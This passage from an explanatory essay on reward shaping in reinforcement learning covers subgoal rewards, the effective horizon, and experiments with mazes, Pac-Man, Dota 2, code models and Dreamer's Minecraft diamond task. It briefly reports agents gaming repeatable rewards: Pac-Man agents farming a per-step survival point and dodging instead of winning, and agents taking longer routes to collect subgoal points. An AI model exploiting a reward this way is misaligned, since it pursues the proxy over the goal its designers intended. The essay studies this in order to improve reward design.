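where the maximum is over the available actions, and r and s′ are the reward and the next state that follow from each action. If only the goal earns a reward, the first sweep gives a positive value to states one step from the goal, the second sweep adds those two steps away, and so on. In Zhai and colleagues' example, a small grid with walls, the start is eight steps from the goal, so a positive value takes eight sweeps to get there. An agent can then reach the goal by always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest value.

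The researchers then placed two one-way subgoals along the route, with no gap longer than three steps. Values spread backwards from the goal and both subgoals at the same time, so three sweeps were enough. In general, the number of sweeps needed falls from the full distance to the goal to the length of the longest gap. The agent doesn't get stuck at a subgoal, because it can't collect the same reward twice and the nearest remaining reward is further along the route.

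For the lock, this result means that subgoals at every third step reduce the number of sweeps from 12 to 3, and the uneven design reduces it to 9. The fourfold reduction in sweeps is much smaller than the 65,536-fold reduction in attempts. Planning work grows in proportion to the gap, while the work of blind search grows exponentially, so most of the work that subgoal rewards remove in the lock is exploration.

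Zhai and colleagues also trained agents that had to explore. In a small maze with a single path, 100 Q-learning agents received 10 points at the exit, and another 100 also received 1 point at each of several marked squares, once per episode. After 36 episodes of training, all of the agents with the extra rewards could reach the exit, but only 10 of those without them could. In a larger maze with locked doors, agents could also earn 2 points for each key they picked up and each door they opened. After 40 episodes, 90 of 100 agents with these subgoal rewards reached the exit, compared with 3 of 100 without them. After 160 episodes, all 100 agents with subgoal rewards reached it, as did 74 of those without.

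### Longer routes and endless survival

In the planning example, the agent has to pass every subgoal in a fixed order, and Zhai and colleagues proved that it still takes the shortest path to the goal. The proof doesn't cover tasks with several routes and different subgoals on each, where the agent may choose a longer route because its subgoals are closer together or more numerous. Minecraft is one of these tasks, since a player can make some of the items in a different order. Its random worlds also violate the proof's assumption that chance plays no part.

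A maze with three routes to the exit shows the trade-off. The shortest route takes 12 steps and has the fewest locked doors. Agents again earned 2 points for each key and each door. When the exit was worth 10 points, they settled on a 24-step route and collected 12 points on the way. When it was worth 1,000, they came close to the shortest route, averaging 12.2 steps after 3,150 training episodes.

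The discount of 0.9 explains the difference. An exit worth 10 points adds 3.1 points to the return if the agent reaches it in 12 steps, and 0.9 if it takes 24. The shortcut therefore gains 2.2 points, which a few extra keys and doors can outweigh. With an exit worth 1,000, the shortcut gains about 225 points, far more than all the keys and doors together.

Subgoal rewards quickly produced agents that could reach the exit, but those agents took much longer to find the short route. When the exit was worth 1,000 points, all 100 agents were reaching it after 150 episodes, in an average of 22.5 steps. Their average fell to 13 steps only after 1,550 episodes.

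A reward that the agent can collect repeatedly may do more harm than just causing a detour, as it did with the bicycle. In Zhai and colleagues' example, the goal is worth 10 points and a subgoal is worth 100 every time the agent enters or stays in it, so no amount of planning leads the agent to the goal.

Their Pac-Man experiment compared one-off and repeatable rewards during learning. Pac-Man wins by eating all the pellets before a ghost catches him. The researchers gave 10 points for a win and −10 for a loss, and added various rewards along the way.

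| Additional reward | Wins after 500 episodes | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Rewarding Pac-Man agents for eating food made learning much faster, but agents without that reward were nearly as good in the end. Adding a point for every step survived must have seemed sensible, since an agent can't win after being caught, but it led to poor results. The agents could earn that point repeatedly without eating anything, and they concentrated on dodging the ghost, which eventually caught them anyway.

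Designers can still use repeatable rewards. Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping them small compared with the reward for the goal, and point to the rewards that OpenAI used for the strategy game Dota 2. An agent earned between 2.25 and 6 points for destroying a major building, which it can do only once, and 0.006 points or less for gaining experience or gold, which it does all the time.

### Why many tasks are easier than the lock

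The lock exaggerates how much an agent needs subgoal rewards, because random play almost never earns a reward in it. Laidlaw and colleagues looked at the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions available at each step. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps to find the best policy, but two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO (which adjusts the policy directly), found it in fewer than 1.5 million steps.

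To explain such results, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a very simple learning procedure:

1. Starting from the current state, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends, and record the total reward. Repeat this m times and take the average.
3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average, move on one step, and start again.

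The procedure has to choose an action for each of the T steps in an episode. Each choice requires Aᵏ sequences with m episodes per sequence, and every episode lasts T steps, so the total is T²Aᵏm steps. This equals T²Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the procedure at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It combines how far ahead the agent has to search exhaustively with how many random trials it needs to judge what comes after.

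For the lock with rewards at every third step, the procedure can try all 64 sequences of three actions and needs only one trial of each, so the effective horizon is about 3. With only a final reward, it is about 12, the full length of the task. Looking one step ahead doesn't help with only a final reward, because random guessing after a correct first action opens the lock once in about 4.2 million attempts. The procedure would need millions of trials to notice that this action was better than the others. With rewards at every third step, one in 16 attempts would earn a reward after a correct first action. This fits *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022), which favours rewards that widen the difference in value between good and bad actions.

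The timing of the rewards has little effect on this procedure. Laidlaw and colleagues considered a task with a point for every correct action and then moved all the points to the end of the episode. The effective horizon stayed short because the final total still reflects how far the agent got. Laud and DeJong's walker, by contrast, learned more slowly with every increase in delay. One likely reason is that Laud and DeJong used Q-learning, which passes values back through the intermediate steps, while Laidlaw and colleagues' procedure compares total rewards directly. Subgoal rewards therefore help both by giving credit for partial success and by giving it early. Some learners don't need the credit early, but in the lock every learner needs credit for partial success.

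Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with the performance of real algorithms in 155 environments without randomness, drawn from Atari games, Procgen video games, and MiniGrid gridworlds. They mapped every reachable state, up to tens of millions per environment. In about two thirds of the environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would earn the most reward if all later actions were random. Across the environments that PPO solved, the number of steps it needed correlated at 0.81 with the prediction from the effective horizon, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

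The measure is worse at predicting the effect of shaping. The researchers made 77 versions of the gridworlds with potential-based rewards. The potentials were the distance to the goal, the number of open doors and the number of objects the agent had picked up. The last two are close to subgoal rewards. The researchers compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change. They also tested an older measure, the effective planning window, which counts how far ahead an agent must look but ignores all rewards beyond that point.

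| Prediction based on | Correlation, PPO | Typical error, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4 times | 0.35 | 12 times |
| Effective planning window | 0.20 | 2.1 times | 0.70 | 12 times |
| Assuming no change | 0.00 | 1.3 times | 0.00 | 1.9 times |

These figures support a weaker claim than Laidlaw and colleagues' conclusion that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping. The effective horizon ranks the effects better than the planning window does for PPO, but worse for DQN. The most accurate prediction of the effect's size was that shaping would change nothing. The error of that prediction is the actual change, so its median error for PPO means that shaping altered training time by a factor of 1.3 or less in half of the cases.

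The comparison includes only gridworlds that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping. It therefore leaves out any task that became solvable only with shaping, so it doesn't show that subgoal rewards rarely matter. Laidlaw and colleagues also measured how long an agent took to find the best policy, whereas Zhai and colleagues' large early gains were in reaching the exit by any route, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

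Real agents can also reuse skills, which neither the lock nor the effective horizon takes into account. In a 30-step version of the game Pong, the effective horizon predicted about 5 billion steps of training, but PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the agents learned once how to hit the ball and then applied the skill in every round. Knowing the first three digits of a code doesn't help an agent find the fourth, but a Minecraft agent that has learned to chop one tree can try the same actions on the next.

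### Ruling out places to search

Bahrpeyma describes the existing explanations of why shaping helps as partial, including Laud and DeJong's and the one in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022). That paper studies how a designer's rough estimate of each state's value can spare an agent from exploring parts of the environment. In its simplest example, the agent starts in the middle of a maze and, without guidance, has to search both halves. If the estimates are clearly higher on the side with the goal, it can soon ignore the other half.

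Gupta and colleagues started from UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by optimism. UCBVI adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions that the agent has rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries them more. An action therefore stays attractive until there is enough evidence that it is worse than the alternatives. They scaled the bonuses by the designer's estimates, so that the agent explores less in states that look poor, and capped the value that the agent can assign to any state.

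The limit depends on a number, β, that describes how good the designer's estimates are. A state's true value under the best policy must be at most β times the designer's estimate. If β is 2, for example, the agent has to allow for a state being worth up to twice the estimate.

Suppose an agent at a junction can earn 0.5 by going right, and the designer estimates that the corridor on the left is worth 0.2. With β at 1.5, the left corridor can be worth at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the agent will stop going left after a few tries and never has to explore the states reachable only through that corridor. With β at 3, the limit is 0.6, so left might still be better and the agent has to keep exploring it. The same estimate lets the agent rule out the corridor only when the margin of error is small enough.

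Gupta and colleagues tested the method in three small mazes and measured how much reward the agents lost during training compared with the best policy. Shaping helped most in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and one side was irrelevant. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led in the same direction. Capping the values usually helped more than scaling the bonuses. Agents did about equally well with β at 1.2 and 1.5, but a very large β hurt performance, especially in the corridors, which have few paths to the goal.

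These agents had far more information than a list of subgoals provides. The researchers produced the estimates by multiplying the true value of every state by a random factor, so they had to solve each maze first. A count of completed subgoals, like the one for the four flags, doesn't help an agent choose between corridors on the way to the next subgoal.

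## Experiments that change the reward and keep the learner

A direct way to measure what subgoal rewards contribute is to train the same agent with and without them. If the algorithm, inputs and amount of training are the same, any difference too large to be luck must come from the rewards. Zhai and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with mazes and Pac-Man games.

Such an experiment measures how a reward affects one learner, and the same reward may help another learner more or less. It also can't separate the effect of the knowledge in a reward from the effect of giving more points, unless the researchers also train an agent that gets points for something arbitrary. Changing only the reward can also be hard. For example, a reward given only at the end of a long task may be useless unless the researchers also change the discount factor.

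### Crossing lasers without a reward

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studied a task that agents fail without subgoal rewards. Four agents, each with its own colour, must get past three coloured laser beams to reach the exits on the other side of a grid. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour by standing in it, so that the others can walk past. An agent that enters a beam of another colour dies, which subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. The team gets 1 point for each agent that reaches an exit and for each gem it collects.

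The team must get past the lasers to finish, but earns no reward for doing so. Early in training, the only feedback the agents get at a laser beam is the penalty when one of them dies. Molinghen and Lenaerts call this zero-incentive dynamics. They define a bottleneck as the smallest set of moves whose removal makes the goal unreachable from the start. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its moves earns more reward than an ordinary step.

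Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms on this task for 4 million steps, with 16 runs each. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX are general methods for teams of agents. HAVEN and MASER are designed to find subgoals on their own and had beaten VDN and QMIX on another benchmark. None of the five learned to complete the task, and the two subgoal methods did no better than VDN. They suspect that both subgoal methods can only use subgoals that already earn a reward. MASER, for instance, looks for subgoals among states with a high expected return, and a state just past a laser doesn't have one if the team has never reached an exit from there.

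The researchers then rewarded each agent the first time it crossed each laser in an episode. With four agents and three lasers, an episode had up to twelve of these rewards, as many as Dreamer had. The rewards were potential-based, so the best policies should stay the same. All five algorithms now learned to get the whole team out.

Both sides of the Minecraft dispute can cite this result. The algorithms failed completely without the added rewards and succeeded completely with them, so the rewards clearly supplied something the algorithms couldn't find on their own. But the agents still had to learn by trial and error which of them should block which beam, where to stand, and how long to wait for the others, because the rewards did not specify any of this.

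The agents may have differed in more than their reward. Those with crossing rewards also received the number of steps since they crossed each laser, so they could tell which rewards they had already collected. The description of the unshaped agents lists no such input. This input probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because all the agents could already see the whole grid.

In a second experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts varied only the timing of the reward. They trained VDN agents on a smaller map with two lasers, giving the crossing reward immediately or after a delay of one to four steps, with 30 runs for each delay. Agents received any outstanding rewards when an episode reached its 28-step limit, so the delay didn't reduce the number of rewards. The sooner the reward followed the crossing, the better the policy the agents learned.

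The designers supplied the same knowledge at every delay, that crossing a laser is progress. So at least part of the benefit comes from making credit assignment easier, as it did for Laud and DeJong's walker. This may also explain why Dreamer doesn't need a reward for placing its crafting table. Once the table is placed, an agent that already has planks and sticks can craft a wooden pickaxe with its next action, so a reward follows almost immediately.

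As with the combination lock, the number of rewards is a poor guide to difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts illustrate this with a small grid that has 101 possible moves, three of which lead to the goal. When they disabled four unrewarded moves, the share of rewarded moves rose from 2.97 to 3.09 percent, but agents moving at random reached the goal less often.

### Human subgoals and random ones

The laser experiments had no comparison with arbitrary subgoals, but Okudo and Yamada (2021) included one in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. They asked ten people, half of them computer science students, to mark two subgoals on a map for each of two navigation tasks. In one task, the agent moved through a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, and a third of its moves went wrong at random. In the other, a pinball game, the agent had to steer a ball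 past obstacles to a target.

For a third task, five people with no background in computer science watched a robot arm fail to pick up a box and carry it to a target. They then wrote down how they would teach it, as if teaching their child. All five gave the same two subgoals, moving the hand to where it could grasp the box and then grasping it. Almost anyone knows this much, and it leaves out how to move the arm.

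Okudo and Yamada turned the subgoals into a potential that rose each time the agent reached the next one. They compared agents trained with this potential to three other groups. One group had the same kind of potential but with randomly chosen subgoals, one had no shaping, and one had the human subgoals with a simpler potential that was positive only while the agent was at a subgoal.

| Task and target | Human subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Human subgoals, simpler form |
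|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: reach the goal within 50 steps | 35.9 episodes | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Pinball: reach the goal within 1,000 steps | 63.7 episodes | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm: succeed in 60% of attempts | 75.1 epochs | 175 | 110 | 189 |

In the two navigation tasks, random subgoals helped almost as much as human ones. This is weak evidence that people's choice of subgoals hardly matters, because many of the random subgoals were also good. Okudo and Yamada estimate that about 65 percent of randomly chosen states in the four rooms lie on a best route to the goal, as do about 20 percent in pinball. A grid has many equally short routes, so a random square is often on one of them.

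None of the random states for the robot arm was on a best route. The human subgoals were much better than the random ones, and this difference was statistically significant, but their difference from no shaping was not. Learning also seems to have been slower with random subgoals than with no shaping, but this may well be chance. A robot will almost never match a randomly generated list of 25 measurements, so an agent with random subgoals would almost never get a bonus and should perform about the same as one with no shaping.

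These results don't support Okudo and Yamada's conclusion that human subgoals outperformed every alternative. In pinball, both human and random subgoals were significantly better than no shaping for three of the four targets, but not significantly different from each other. In the four-rooms task, human subgoals, random subgoals and no shaping did not differ significantly, but the fourth group's results varied enormously, which could have hidden a real difference between the other three.

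That fourth group also shows that good subgoals can do harm. In the four rooms, the group needed seven times as many episodes as agents without shaping, even though its subgoals came from the same people. By Wiewiora's equivalence, its potential acts as an initial guess that the subgoals are better than any other state, including those further along the route. The agent has to unlearn this before it will move on. The other potential keeps its higher value after the agent leaves a subgoal, so the agent loses almost nothing by moving on.

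The size of the bonus mattered too. Okudo and Yamada tried several sizes for each navigation task and found that a bonus one hundredth the size of the goal reward worked best. In the four-rooms task, a bonus as large as the goal reward could make learning worse.

Minecraft is probably closer to the robot arm than to the four rooms. The game has hundreds of items, most of which are not needed to get a diamond, so twelve items drawn at random would include few useful ones. The choice of the twelve therefore probably carries information, which supports the critics. The researchers' five untrained participants show that such information can be ordinary.

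### Distance rewards in Minecraft and on a robot arm

Designers can also help an agent by changing what it sees or the order in which it trains. *Comparing Reward Shaping, Visual Hints, and Curriculum Learning* (Pocius, Isele and colleagues, 2018) compared these methods with reward shaping in Minecraft. The agent ran forward at full speed and only had to steer left, right or straight on until it reached a target. The shaping was a distance reward that deducted more points the further the agent was from the target. The visual hints were blue squares on the floor. The curriculum was one of four sequences made from two training rooms.

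The researchers trained 16 DQN agents, one for each combination of four curricula, hints or no hints, and shaping or no shaping. They tested each agent in 120 two-room layouts and measured how far from the target it ended up. They then used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among its possible causes.

| Factor | Share of the variation (sum of squares) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
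| Curriculum and hints in combination | 598 | 0.0000000000014 |
| Curriculum and test room in combination | 392 | 0.000014 |
| Curriculum alone | 364 | 0.000000089 |
| Curriculum, hints and shaping in combination | 107 | 0.014 |
| Curriculum and shaping in combination | 86 | 0.037 |
| Variation not explained by any factor | 18,771 | |

Shaping alone had no significant effect on the final distance. Pocius and colleagues report that it had more effect on the time and number of actions the agents needed. They conclude that curricula and hints deserve more attention for such navigation tasks.

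This is fairly weak evidence. The factors left about 90 percent of the variation unexplained. The researchers also trained only one network for each combination, so a network that happened to train well would make its curriculum look good in all 120 rooms. We can infer little from the result about the twelve items, because a distance reward for crossing two rooms is a very different kind of help. But it does show that a curriculum can help more than a shaped reward, which is why it matters that Dreamer had no curriculum.

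In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues found a case where shaping ruined learning. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, to hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. The basic reward was −1 for each step the object was not at its target and 0 otherwise. The target changed each episode, and the agent received the target's position as an input.

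DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, solved none of the three tasks with this reward. It almost never got the object to the target by chance, so almost every attempt received the same low reward. Hindsight experience replay lets the algorithm learn from these failures by changing the target afterwards. If the robot pushes the box to the wrong place, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time as if that place had been the target. This second copy counts as a success, so the algorithm can learn from it how to push a box. With this method, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

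Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the basic reward with distance rewards of the form

r = λdᵖ − d′ᵖ,

where d and d′ are the distances from the object to the target before and after the step. With λ = 1, the agent earns a reward for reducing the distance. With λ = 0, it pays a penalty on every step that depends on the remaining distance. The researchers tried both, with p set to 1 and 2. DDPG failed all three tasks with every version, whether or not it used hindsight. Rescaling the rewards didn't help, and neither did an extra reward for moving the hand towards the object.

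The researchers give two likely reasons. The distance reward differs from their measure of success, which was whether the object ended close enough to the target. It also penalizes pushing the box the wrong way, which an untrained agent will often do. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all.

Distance rewards aren't always this bad. In a simpler test, the agent had to turn one string of ones and zeros into another by flipping one digit at a time. The basic reward was enough for strings of up to 13 digits, and hindsight raised this to 50. A distance reward also solved the problem. Each flip brings the string one digit closer to the target or takes it one digit further away, so the agent gets useful feedback from its first action. With the robot arm, the distance from the box to its target doesn't change until the hand touches the box, and an untrained agent's first touches are as likely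 to push the box away from the target as toward it.

The final-only reward worked only with hindsight experience replay, and the shaped rewards failed with or without it. How well a reward works therefore depends on the algorithm that learns from it, and better algorithms can reduce the need for shaping. The robot did get other help in learning to pick up the box, since half of the training episodes started with the box already in its grip. The researchers later found that this was unnecessary if they sometimes placed the target on the table.

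Andrychowicz and colleagues also come close to the critics' view. They write that some reward would make any given problem easy, but that designing it takes a lot of knowledge and may "not be much easier than directly scripting the policy". They have in mind carefully weighted formulas, such as a five-term one that other researchers used to teach a robot to stack bricks. These take far more work to design than a list of items worth one point each.

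### Winning as the only reward in Dota 2

In 2017, OpenAI presented a program that played one-on-one games of Dota 2. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan (2017) assumed the program's reward must include more than winning and losing. He thought a reward for the result alone "barely kisses the realm of possibility".

OpenAI later tested such a reward on the full game, in which two teams of five play for about 45 minutes. Its agents, called OpenAI Five, chose among thousands of possible actions at each of around 20,000 steps per game. According to OpenAI, they started with random behaviour and didn't learn from recordings of human games. In April 2019, they beat the world champions.

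*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the champion version's detailed shaped reward. The team wrote it at the start of the project from its members' knowledge of the game and changed it little afterwards. Besides the rewards for buildings, gold and experience, the agents lost 1 point when their character died and 0.15 points for each second they spent in the wrong part of the map. That last penalty comes close to prescribing how to play. The shaped reward was meant to simplify credit assignment. Berner and colleagues say they modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping, but that the guarantees of that method don't apply.

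They also trained a smaller version that was rewarded only for the result of the game. To their surprise, it learned to consistently beat a program with hand-written rules. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play scores 0, the hand-written program about 100 and the champion version 254. A lead of 10 points corresponds to winning about 85 percent of games. This smaller version needed far more games than the shaped version to reach the same level, and it played the opening less well than the later fights.

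The comparison doesn't isolate the reward, because the researchers also changed the discount. The time horizon was about 180 seconds in the shaped version and about an hour in the win-only version. The researchers had good reason to lengthen it, because at the start of a 45-minute game, the shorter horizon discounts a final win to less than a millionth of its value. Agents rewarded only for winning would then have had almost no incentive to play the opening well. With the longer horizon, the win keeps about 44 percent of its value.

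A final-only reward is also much easier to learn from in Dota 2 than in Minecraft. OpenAI Five trained mostly against copies of itself, and one side wins every finished game, however badly both play. Even a beginner therefore receives rewards, and its opponents improve at the same pace. A beginner in Minecraft that earns a point only for a diamond will get nothing. The main difficulty in Dota 2 is working out which of 20,000 steps led to the win, and the experiment shows that an algorithm with enough games can do this from the final reward alone. It doesn't show that the same algorithm could find a reward that random play never reaches.

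The experiment also does not show whether a win-only agent could have beaten the champions, because Berner and colleagues ran it only on a small scale. Both versions had human help outside the reward, since hand-written rules determined which equipment the agents bought and which abilities they improved.

### Partial credit for language models

Language models, by contrast, have already learned from large amounts of text and code before reinforcement learning begins, so their first attempts are far from random. A model that writes programs may solve many problems before it receives any reward.

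In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model benefits from partial credit. They used problems from programming competitions, which come with automatic tests. Some tests have inputs small enough for a slow program to handle, while others have inputs so large that only an efficient program finishes within the time and memory limits. They first trained separate copies of a model with pass-fail rewards. To earn the reward, one copy had to pass only the tests with the smallest inputs, while others also had to pass tests with larger inputs. The strictest reward required passing every test.

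Stricter rewards changed how the models failed much more than how often they succeeded. On hard problems, a model with 32 billion parameters exceeded the time or memory limit in 17.3 percent of attempts after training on tests with inputs of up to 1,000 characters, and in 8.7 percent after training on all tests. But its share of wrong answers and crashes rose from 37.5 to 49.0 percent. Both versions solved about 62 percent of the problems in the full benchmark. In a plot of one kind of failure against the other, the models lay along a single trade-off curve.

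Partial credit didn't improve the model's final solve rate. Zheng and colleagues set six levels of input size and gave a program one sixth of a point for each level it passed, so a program that handled inputs of up to 10,000 characters but failed on larger ones earned half a point. This made the reward smoother, but the model's failures lay on the same curve as before. A second version, which gave credit on a continuous scale, did slightly worse.

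The researchers explain this with a simplified calculation. Suppose training maximizes the reward but penalizes the model for moving away from its original policy π₀, with β as the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β).

The partial-credit reward R is the average of the six pass-fail rewards. Because adding numbers in an exponent multiplies the results, the best policy for R is a blend of the best policies for the six separate rewards, specifically their geometric mean, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Zheng and colleagues point out that their actual training did not include the penalty this argument assumes, so the argument is an intuition and not a proof.

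They also suggest a simpler reason, that the model can't tell from partial credit why a program failed. To test this, they showed the model its failed programs with statistics on the test results and let it try again. Another model got the same number of extra attempts without this information. The informed model solved 62.6 percent of the benchmark on its first attempt, compared with 61.2 percent for the other. It also repaired 17.9 percent of its failed programs on hard problems, compared with 14.2 percent. The gains were smaller and less consistent in the other settings they tried.

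Minecraft players need earlier items to get later ones, but the levels in this experiment don't build on each other in the same way. A slow program that passes the small tests often can't be improved into an efficient one, because the efficient one needs a different method. The result therefore applies to partial credit for an imperfect final answer. It doesn't rule out a benefit from rewarding useful steps along the way, which other researchers have tried with code models.

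Partial credit is also less necessary when the model already has some skill. During training, the model writes 16 answers to each problem and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all 16 earn the same reward, the researchers skip the problem. A model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time has a 99.7 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁶) of at least one success in 16 attempts, so a pass-fail reward gives it plenty to learn from. If it succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, that chance falls to 1.6 percent, and the model is nearly in the position of an untrained agent facing the combination lock. Pretraining on human play can similarly help a Minecraft agent reach rewards it would never find through random actions.

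Zheng and colleagues did use a shaped reward where their model lacked a skill. Before the main experiments on tool use, they wanted the model to test its programs with a tool it had never used, which accepts typed input. They put a few examples in its instructions and gave it a full point for a correct solution if it used the tool in its first turn. Correct solutions with less desirable tool use earned 0.8, 0.5 or 0 points, and they penalized wrong solutions less if the model had tried a tool.

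This reward favours a particular way of solving the problem, as critics say the Minecraft rewards do, and it does so so strongly that a correct answer can earn nothing. But after a second round that encouraged the model to check its programs for speed, the researchers trained the original model on successful examples from that round and switched to a reward for correctness alone. They didn't train a version without the earlier rewards, so it isn't clear how much of the new skill came from those rewards and how much from the examples in the instructions.

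## Minecraft experiments that keep the rewards and change the algorithm

Researchers can test whether the twelve rewards give agents the solution by training several algorithms with the same rewards in the same game. If the rewards were enough to lead an agent to a diamond, any competent algorithm should find one. If one algorithm finds diamonds and the others don't, the rewards alone can't explain its success.

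The algorithms being compared need to have performed well on other tasks, because a bad learner can fail even with a perfect reward. Müller and Kudenko's agent failed when it started with unsuitable values, even though its reward contained the whole solution to a grid. Changing only the algorithm can show that the rewards aren't enough, but not whether the successful algorithm needed them.

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the preprint of their Nature paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues compared Dreamer with three established algorithms on the twelve-item task. They trained each algorithm for 100 million steps.

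### How Dreamer learns

Dreamer has a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. The other three algorithms learn from their experience of the game without such a model. Dreamer's training consists of five processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent plays the game and stores what it observes, does and earns. Its memory holds five million steps.
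2. The world model learns from these recordings. It compresses each observation into a short code, then uses the code and the agent's action to predict the next code, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. It also has to reconstruct the original observation from the code, so the code can't leave out too much.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the world model generates short sequences of what might happen next. Hafner and colleagues call this imagination. It doesn't require the game to run.
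4. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the return from each imagined state. It is Dreamer's value function.
5. A third network, the actor, is Dreamer's policy. It makes an action more likely if the imagined return was higher than the critic expected, and less likely if it was lower. It also gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

When Dreamer plays, the actor simply picks an action from the current code. It doesn't use the world model to plan ahead.

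The imagined sequences are only 15 steps long, which is three quarters of a second of play. Dreamer accounts for later rewards through the critic. In the notation of the preprint's first version, Hafner and colleagues calculate the return of an imagined state as

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁],

where r is the predicted reward, c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, v is the critic's estimate, and λ is 0.95. At the end of the sequence, the critic's estimate replaces everything that would come later. Suppose a log is 30 steps away. The critic first learns that states within 15 steps of the log are valuable. Imagined sequences that end in those states then give value to earlier ones. A gap of 1,000 steps is as long as 67 such sequences, so value has to pass back through the critic many times. The critic also trains on stretches of real play, though with less weight.

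The designers' list of items affects all this only through the rewards that the world model learns to predict. In a separate experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer relied mostly on reconstructing its observations to form useful codes, and much less on predicting rewards and values. This result is an average across tasks, so it doesn't show how much reconstruction matters in Minecraft, but it suggests that Dreamer learns much of how a game works from a signal that doesn't depend on the reward.

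### The inputs and the simplified controls

At each step, the agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image, its inventory count for each of the game's more than 400 items, the item in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath levels.

Dreamer also received the largest number of each item that it had held so far in the episode. An agent that has turned its only log into planks has no log in its inventory, but it can't earn the log reward again. The maximum count for logs is still one, which shows that the reward has already been earned. Without this input, Dreamer would have to remember what it had already collected in order to predict its next reward.

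The researchers also simplified the controls. They set the game's speed multiplier for breaking blocks to 100 so that the agent could break them faster. A jump normally requires holding the key for longer than one step, so they kept it pressed for 200 milliseconds. They also kept the agent from looking more than 60 degrees up or down. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the 25 actions are specific to the diamond task and don't let the agent craft everything in the game's 379 recipes. This restriction gives the agent less to search through, because it can't make most of the items that are useless for the task.

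One change was closer to a bug fix. The researchers built their task on MineRL, a Minecraft research environment that originally ended an episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. Sometimes the diamond fell on the ground and the episode ended before the agent could pick it up and earn the reward, so the researchers removed this rule.

### Four algorithms with the same rewards

The three other algorithms were PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow. IMPALA trains a policy and a value function on experience from many copies of a game, and Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN. Hafner and colleagues report these results after 100 million steps:

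| Algorithm | Average return per episode | Runs that found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 9.1 | All 10 |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | None |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | None |
| PPO | 5.1 | None |

Since each item is worth one point and the health rewards are small, the return is roughly the number of different items the agent collected. PPO averaged about five, enough to get a wooden pickaxe. Dreamer averaged about nine, enough to include iron ore and a furnace.

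Several of the other algorithms made iron pickaxes in some episodes. They then had everything they needed to get a diamond, which would have earned another point, but none of them found one in 100 million steps. This is strong evidence against the claim that the list contains the solution. However, all four algorithms learned to make tools, so the list seems to help very different learners.

Tuning probably doesn't explain Dreamer's lead. The researchers tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft, but ran Dreamer with the same settings they used for more than 150 other tasks. PPO also used the same settings for every task. But all four algorithms had the same amount of play, not the same amount of computation. Dreamer trained on each recorded step about 32 times, while PPO made three passes through its data. With more play, PPO might have caught up.

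At 20 steps per second, 100 million steps are about 58 days of play. The researchers ran 64 copies of the game at once, so training took about nine days on a single graphics processor. Scientific American's figure of about nine days of "continuous play" for Dreamer to find a diamond matches this computing time, not the 58 days of play.

With these rewards, even Dreamer, the best of the four algorithms, usually made good progress along the list but almost always missed the last item, the diamond. By the end of training, it obtained one in only 0.4 percent of its episodes. That rate is compatible with finding a diamond in every run, because a run has at least 2,700 episodes. An agent with a constant success rate of 0.4 percent has a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one diamond in 1,000 episodes. The fact that every run found a diamond therefore doesn't show that the agent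 could find one reliably.

### The same rewards with an earlier Dreamer

The first version of the preprint, from January 2023, reported weaker results with the same item rewards. Hafner and colleagues trained 40 agents for 100 million steps each, and 24 of them collected all twelve items in at least one episode. They did so in 50 episodes in total, and the most successful agent did so in six. The first diamond came after 29.3 million steps, and the median was 74 million, or about six weeks of play.

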